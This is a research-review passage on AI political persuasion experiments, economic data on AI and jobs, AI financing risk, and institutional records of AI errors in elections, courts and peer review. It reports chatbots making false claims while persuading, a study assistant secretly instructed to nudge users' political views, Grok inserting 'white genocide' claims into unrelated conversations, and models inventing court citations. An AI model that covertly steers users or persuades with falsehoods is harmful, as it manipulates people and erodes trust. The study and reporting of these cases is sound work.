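*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest of these studies. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each participant rated a statement, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers compared several ways of increasing this effect.

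| Change to the AI | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasiveness (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. No method of personalisation added more than one point. This small effect is more surprising, because many people have feared that AI would tailor its arguments to each voter's weaknesses.

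Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. They found that this raised the effect of a small open-source model from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result suggests that persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on a model's size, so a small group with modest computers could get much of the persuasiveness available to the few companies with the largest models, without any of the safeguards that large companies build into their products.

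The most persuasive chatbots made the most checkable factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing chatbots to use evidence made them more persuasive than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But chatbots that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims across the study as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions.

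The models' errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When the researchers instructed one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would also make about seven false claims to each person, because 30% of its 22.5 checkable claims per conversation would be inaccurate.

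It is less certain whether conversation itself makes AI much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger *Science* study, reading a 200-word message by the model GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and talking to the model added another 3.6 points.

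### Candidates, petitions and donations

An opinion about a policy is probably easier to change than a vote. In a *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

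*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, puts the typical effect on Americans at two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more than an average political advertisement achieves. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Scientific American), and the shift was about ten points, according to an article republished by Brewminate. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because nearly every American already had a firm view of Trump.

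In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. Rand also warned, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that a chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims by leaving others out. Checking the accuracy of each claim would not detect this.

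While these experiments measured stated opinions, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signatories, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Seven minutes of conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about eight pence more of a small bonus payment.

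The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across the 15 versions in the first experiment. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still increased signatures by 16.2 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, and mostly got signatures from people who already had. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its supporters to act without changing many minds, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss this.

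Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation. The result doesn't show that AI could get people to do something demanding or risky, such as striking or joining a banned protest.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so AI would change more if it persuades better than they do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations with strangers, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

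| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. Their results improved by one point, which could easily have been luck. In the main opinion experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

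The AI's lead came from how much it could write, rather than from arguing better claim for claim. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The rules of the experiment may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because debaters could not paste in prepared text, as real campaign staff could.

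Even so, the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after weeks of preparation. The supply of such debaters is limited, but a campaign can run as many copies of an AI as it can pay for. Listeners were also poor at spotting errors. Their judgments of whether a persuader had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

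AI also did better than human canvassers at raising money. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They and the AI each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up found no remaining effect on donations. A two-point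 change that lasts for months after one short chat is still remarkable, though far smaller than the effects first reported.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tests a different case, in which people use an AI assistant for their own purposes and its owner has secretly given it a political goal. A company could do this by changing a few lines of instructions, though a clumsy attempt can be obvious, as Grok's remarks about South Africa showed in 2025.

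The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In the stealth group, the assistant followed secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation about jobs, money or a related subject gave it a natural opening. It did so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A control group used the same assistant without the secret instructions. The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

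Stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no ballot proposal. Stealth persuasion changed the result by about one percentage point, and the overt conversation changed it by 21.

The margin of error on the one-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result doesn't rule out a three-point shift, which would decide many elections. However, Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue. They chose this topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money.

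The stealth group was also slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Customers who could switch to a rival for free might have left.

### How much of the gap comes from exposure

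Many people in the stealth group never saw the argument. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of them had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share who had seen it to 60% by the end.

If the other 40% were unaffected, the whole effect came from the people who met the topic. The average effect on them was therefore

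0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still only about a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues made a stricter version of this calculation. They counted only conversations in which the assistant argued the side it had been assigned, and subtracted the share of people who would have had one anyway. This left a difference in exposure of 51 percentage points and an effect of 0.068, or about a fifth of the overt one.

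Low exposure explains only a small part of the gap between stealth persuasion and the overt conversation, which had about ten times the effect. If stealth persuasion had reached everybody, and the people it missed had responded like the rest, its effect would have been less than twice as large. The overt conversation would still have been about six times as effective.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how little the stealth assistant said about basic income. A typical stealth conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned it, while the overt chatbot wrote about 212 words, all on one subject. This fits the British finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims. But repeating the brief mentions did not seem to make them more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations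 as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, whereas someone in the stealth group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of seeing the argument was 0.14, or about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

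In an earlier test on the same platform, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had secret instructions to present social media favourably. These instructions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. This suggests that hidden instructions can work fairly well when a person spends a whole conversation on the subject.

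### Why the two designs disagree

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the overt conversation moved people by 0.49 of a step on a five-point scale. The scale has four steps from end to end, so this is equivalent to about 12 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues, studying the same question with different participants and a different issue, found a similar effect for AI in Britain.

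The total effect of AI on public opinion depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation, how much it moves them, and how much of the change lasts. In paid experiments, everyone has the conversation, and its effect is usually measured immediately. These experiments are good evidence of how much AI can persuade a willing listener, but they can't show how many people would choose to listen. In the field experiment, people chose their own subjects, and they seldom chose politics. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although these were a few weeks away when the trial ended.

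A rough calculation shows why the number of conversations matters so much. If each overt conversation changed the result by 21 points among the people who had one, a campaign would need to reach about one voter in twenty to move the overall result by one point. If 40% of the effect survived until polling day, it would need to reach about one in eight. Both figures assume that voters would respond to a campaign as paid participants responded to a survey about an issue that few of them had thought much about.

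### What the experiments leave out

A campaign can start a political conversation itself by sending a text message and letting an AI handle the replies, as some campaigns reportedly do. Neither design tests this kind of persuasion, which is overt but which people are free to ignore. Most people would probably ignore the message, but sending it costs very little, and those who replied would be having the kind of conversation that persuades people. An experiment could send such messages to randomly chosen voters and include all of them in the results, even those who never replied.

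Participants in these experiments heard one side, whereas voters in a campaign hear several, because opponents reply. The AI and the debaters talked to different people, so no listener heard them argue with each other. If two parties had equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out. It would not cancel out if one party had much better AI, or if the company supplying both had decided which positions its model would defend. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in the second case power would go to the supplier even if every campaign had equal access.

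Eight weeks is also short compared with the years many people will spend with one assistant. Average trust in the experimental assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in the first month, and the stealth effect was larger among people who trusted it more, though this difference could be due to chance. If trust kept growing, small nudges might matter more, as in Oberman's model of an adviser that builds reliance. Their effects might also fade quickly. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the effect was so small. The trial also steered the assistant through instructions alone, so a company that retrained its model to persuade might persuade more effectively.

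The effect of changed opinions on institutions is even less certain. Campaigns exist to persuade voters, so an election in which AI changed many minds could still be fair. Elections would become worse at correcting mistakes if voters relied on false claims they could not recognise, and the British experiments give some reason to expect this. An election would lose legitimacy if the losing side believed AI had manipulated the result, even if AI had changed hardly any votes. None of these experiments measured whether people still accepted election results, or whether journalists and opponents corrected the AI's claims.

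Testing this would require randomising whole towns instead of individuals, because people discuss politics with their neighbours and the effects could spread or cancel out. Synthetic consensus would need a separate experiment, because a participant who talks to one chatbot doesn't see what looks like many people agreeing.

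## What economic data show about jobs, income and finance

Economists can't randomly assign AI across an economy, so they compare workers, firms and occupations that have used it to different degrees. They can use the results to test the argument that people will lose influence over the economy as AI takes over their work. If this has begun, workers' share of national income should be falling. Household spending should be shrinking as a share of output, because most households live mainly on wages. Governments should be getting less of their revenue from pay and more from capital, and employers should be training fewer beginners for work that AI may soon do.

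AI also creates a financial risk, because companies have borrowed heavily to build it. That risk doesn't depend on AI replacing anyone.

### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues start from a US labour share of about 60% of GDP, which they describe as stable for over a century, and consumer spending of about 70% of GDP. Newer official data put labour's share lower, at 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026).

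Part of the difference comes from what the figures cover. The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, so it leaves out government, where most measured output is pay. The Commerce Department's measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all income earned in the country, and it fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which this share was below half.

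The Bureau's own series for labour's share has also fallen, from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The decline began long before chatbots, and GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among its causes. In the latest nine months the share fell by another point, about three times the average pace since 2000. But nine months is a short period, and labour's share can dip when output per worker jumps and pay takes time to catch up.

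Labour's share of income has fallen, as predicted, but the data don't show how much of the fall, if any, AI caused. A falling share also doesn't mean workers are getting poorer. If output grew by 10% while labour's share fell from 54% to 53%, total pay would still rise by about 8%. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as relative disempowerment.

### Household spending and taxes

Household demand shows no sign yet of collapsing. Consumer spending rose in the third quarter of 2026 and helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth was faster than in the second quarter mainly because investment and government spending picked up.

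A small fall in consumer spending's share of GDP would be hard to interpret, because an investment boom lowers that share even if households buy as much as before. The share could also hold steady while wages fell relative to profits, because shareholders spend some of those profits. Production would then shift towards what shareholders want, but consumer spending's share of GDP would not show the change.

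The income that governments can tax has moved towards capital. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that corporate profits rose by $384.0 billion in the second quarter and $206.0 billion in the third. It is harder to tell whether tax revenue has also moved towards capital, because corporate tax's share of government revenue may not reflect such a shift. Shareholders pay tax on dividends through their personal income tax, and companies can often deduct the cost of new equipment, so an investment boom may hold down corporate tax while profits rise. A proper test would separate tax on pay from tax on all capital income.

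If income shifted from pay to profits, the effect might first appear as a shortfall in tax revenue. Suppose a government taxed pay at 30% and profits at 15%. Each 1% of national income that moved from pay to profits would reduce its revenue by 0.15% of national income. It could cover the gap by raising taxes on capital or by borrowing.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The best evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

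Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of the young workers they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19%. The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the data show no general loss of jobs.

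Employers made this change by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay stayed almost the same. This partly supports the prediction about training, since a firm that hires fewer beginners has fewer people to train. But the payroll records don't show how much training each beginner receives.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those in which they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment among young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. It showed no such pattern where people mostly worked with the AI, and employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. These results would fit with AI replacing beginners and helping experienced staff. However, the conversations came from Claude's users in general, so they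 may not reflect how employers in each occupation use AI.

### Interest rates and other possible causes

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates lead firms to hire less, which hurts beginners most. If rates explained the gap, the jobs most sensitive to them should have done worst. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs are, if anything, less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI.

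They then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences one at a time. Employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations before any adjustment, and 17.8 points less after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

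Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9.1 points, and adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together left a gap of 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt exposed jobs more because more of them require degrees. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, which education alone would not explain.

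Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of the link. In the ADP records, adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap but still left it at about 15 points.

Exposed jobs had also followed a different path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic they gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points reversed that gain, but the other 17 took young workers' employment below its earlier relative level. If the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022.

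The American Community Survey, a large national government survey, shows a weaker pattern than the ADP data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed jobs grew by 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's sample includes few very small firms, so some young people may have found work at businesses it misses. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker (2026), who found a pattern similar to ADP's in government employment records.

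Larger American employers have probably cut entry-level hiring substantially in jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause of part of this decline, but the study does not show a national loss of 19%.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, identified who was actually using AI by surveying workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They received answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked these answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared the records of adopters and non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

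The average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the results rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or change whom they hired, including among early-career workers.

Work did change for some chatbot users. Among those whose employers actively supported AI, about 17% had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% of other users. Some of these tasks involved checking AI output or fitting AI into a team's routines. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. Pay for those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay, but they were too few to raise average pay. These findings count against the idea that employers need people less as soon as they adopt AI.

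### Why the American and Danish results differ

The two studies agree on more than their headline results suggest. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline, which counts against the view that firms are simply replacing junior staff with chatbots.

The two studies differ mainly in their comparison groups. The American study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, such as accounting with construction. The Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, compares accountants whose employers encouraged chatbots with accountants whose employers did not. Suppose every accounting firm hired fewer beginners, including firms without AI that expected to adopt it soon or were losing clients to rivals that had. The American comparison would find a large effect and the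 Danish one would find none. The same would happen if clients cut spending on accountants for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers using the American method therefore risk attributing to AI other changes that affect whole occupations, while those using the Danish method can miss AI's effects on firms that have not adopted it.

The studies also focus on different workers. The Danish pay results mostly concern people who already had jobs, while the American shortfall consists largely of people employers never hired. This explains only part of the difference in results, because Humlum and Vestergaard also checked hiring at each workplace.

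The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks with little supervision, so they can't show any effect those agents have had on jobs since. But the American gap had already opened by then, so timing explains less of the difference between the two countries' results than it might seem to. A better study would follow adopters and non-adopters through 2026 and measure how much business each group had taken from the other.

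### Borrowing to build AI

In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the previous year's amount. The 2026 figure is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

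Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales look healthy, but they depend on a customer it funds. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and those sales, and lenders to either company may lose money at the same time. Opaque financing makes this worse, because lenders who don't know who will bear the losses may stop lending to everyone.

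The trouble could then spread to investors who hold no AI assets. Hedge funds often buy assets with borrowed money. When prices fall, their lenders demand more collateral, so the funds have to sell other assets, including government bonds. Those sales push down more prices and can cause losses at the banks that lent to the funds. Banks may then lend less to ordinary businesses. Part of this chain occurred recently. The Bank reported that hedge funds cutting their debts had helped to push up the French government's borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited, and the Bank judged that British banks had been resilient.

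Kulveit and colleagues' argument about jobs depends on AI succeeding, whereas a financial crisis is more likely if AI disappoints. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey named overvalued returns, late profits and weaker public trust as dangers, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If data centres earn half of what investors expected, their owners could be unable to repay their debts, even if AI has replaced few workers. A crisis is also possible if AI transforms the economy, because the profits might come after the debts fall due or go to companies other than those that borrowed.

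Such a crisis would be a societal-scale risk but probably not an existential one. Recovery could still be slow because, as the Bank noted, high public debt leaves governments less able to respond to the next shock.

### How long a real break would take to appear

Payroll data would show a sudden fall in hiring within months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published figures for June 2026 in August, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month. Working out the cause of a fall would take much longer. Researchers first reported the gap among young workers almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and they were still arguing about its cause a year later.

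Labour's share of income would be a slower warning sign. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but Quartz (2026) later reported a revised figure of 53.7%. Since 2000 the share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year. If AI doubled that pace, the extra fall after a year would be about the size of that revision. Economists would probably need several years to distinguish the change from ordinary variation, and a recession could hide it for longer, because firms cut entry-level hiring in recessions anyway.

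The loss of training would take longest to show up in the data. A firm that hires no junior accountants in 2026 may not run short of senior ones until the 2030s, and by then it may have little choice but to rely on AI. Workers who wanted to resist while employers still needed them might therefore have to act on incomplete hiring data, years before the national accounts could confirm that they were right.

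## Records from elections, courts, peer review and chatbot use

Courts, conferences and AI companies often notice problems with AI long before those problems could affect the national accounts, and many keep records of them. These records leave out any problems that nobody noticed.

### Elections

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's Democratic primary. Investigators traced the call to a political consultant, whom the US communications regulator fined $6 million. Biden won the primary. Few election cases are better documented, yet nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call.

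Counts of deepfakes have the same weakness. Schroeder and colleagues cite examples from the 2024 campaigns in four countries, but such lists only record what people made, not how many voters believed it.

An influence operation can also damage an election without changing many votes. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly come first. It is unclear how much the campaign relied on AI or how many votes it gained him. Romanians still had to vote again in 2025, and many of Georgescu's supporters saw the annulment itself as the attack on democracy.

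Private conversations with AI are harder to trace than phone calls to thousands of people or videos on TikTok. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold conversations with voters. The voter is the only witness to each conversation and may not know that the other party is a machine. Counting the Americans who chatted with a campaign's AI before the November 2026 midterms would require the campaigns' own logs. A small number of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots had little effect.

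Ordinary AI assistants probably had few chances to influence votes. In the stealth persuasion trial by Velez and colleagues, participants mentioned divisive subjects such as abortion, immigration and the war in Iran less often than jobs and the economy.

### Grok and South Africa

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok receives before each conversation and began publishing those instructions.

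The episode shows that one change to a chatbot's instructions can put the same political claim in front of many people, and that xAI's checks did not prevent this. The episode is poor evidence of what would happen if a company steered its users carefully. People noticed because the claim had nothing to do with their questions. If Grok had made it only to users who asked about South African politics, they might have taken it for an ordinary answer. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders spot a repeat, but it would not reveal a bias that a company had trained into the model.

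### Invented citations in court

Courts have the most detailed public record. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a judge ruled on sanctions for such citations in June 2023. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a worldwide list of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material.

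In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year. Charlotin had found 912 by late January 2026 and 1,398 by early May. Vaquill (2026), an AI vendor, reported a total of 2,184 on 10 October. The list grew by about five decisions a day both from January to May and from May to October, compared with an average of under two a day in 2025. The problem is much bigger than it was a year ago, but it may have stopped accelerating, or Charlotin may have reached the limit of what one person can track.

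Lawyers account for about 40% of the American cases, and people representing themselves for the other 60%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The library also cites research in which leading legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, so paying for specialist software does not fully solve the problem.

These totals are very small compared with the tens of millions of cases that American courts receive each year, but they are also incomplete. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797, so even careful counts of written decisions can differ by a third. None of these counts includes invented citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but never mentioned in writing.

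Mistakes by officials are rarer in the list but more worrying, because judges are supposed to catch other people's mistakes. In two cases, a higher court corrected the error. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in May 2026, in a case where Charlotin attributes the false citations to both the prosecutor and the judge. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on decisions that did not exist.

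AI can also distort evidence in ways that no database search would reveal. A lawyer can look up a citation, but not whether a witness would have used the words in an AI-written statement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases with AI problems in judgments from England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would get the offender the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge the four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

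### How judges have responded

Judges often only warn people who represent themselves. Lawyers have had to pay penalties, typically of a few thousand dollars, and some have faced harsher sanctions. Alabama's Supreme Court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's future filings and referred the matter to the bar. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed another lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

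Since Florida's Supreme Court amended the rules in May 2026, anyone who files a document there has to verify that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate.

Legal publishers had to adapt too. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to the ruling as a warning, and Lexis and Westlaw copied the invented text into their databases, with links to other invented cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image that nobody could search or link to. They now put a notice on any decision that discusses invented citations. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* at least 265 times. UNC Law Library found that only one had cited the invented case, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

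So far, courts have been able to correct this kind of error, which counts against the strongest version of Hartzog and Silbey's argument that AI destroys institutions. But correction takes time, and judges have complained that invented citations distract them from the merits of their cases. Correction also works best on mistakes that are easy to check. Discovering that a brief has misdescribed a real decision takes much longer, because somebody has to read the decision.

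### A conference that changed its rules

Peer review faces a similar problem, since AI has made papers much easier to write but specialists still have to judge them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where conferences serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other fields. A committee of specialists assesses the submissions and selects papers for presentation. STOC received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026, and its public list shows 1,665 for 2027.

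The committee worried mainly that authors would not understand their own results, rather than that the papers would be wrong. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it said that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk, although one purpose of the conference is for researchers to learn from one another. The committee also expected more mediocre papers from people unfamiliar with the field's standards. After what it called intense debates, it voted for five changes.

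| New rule | Committee's reason | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No author may appear on more than five papers | Leaves time for meaningful discussion of each paper | Does not limit the number of authors |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid | Reviewers may favour famous researchers |
| All submissions are public | Discourages unfinished drafts, and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Outsiders can work out whose papers the committee rejected |
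| An author must explain the paper in a video | Shows whether the authors understand their result | Favours confident speakers |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking | Reviewers may rely on it too much |

The video requirement is the most inventive of these. AI can write a paper in hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which total nearly 700 hours. The main weakness is that an author could rehearse a script written by AI. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would take up reviewers' time, which the committee is trying to save.

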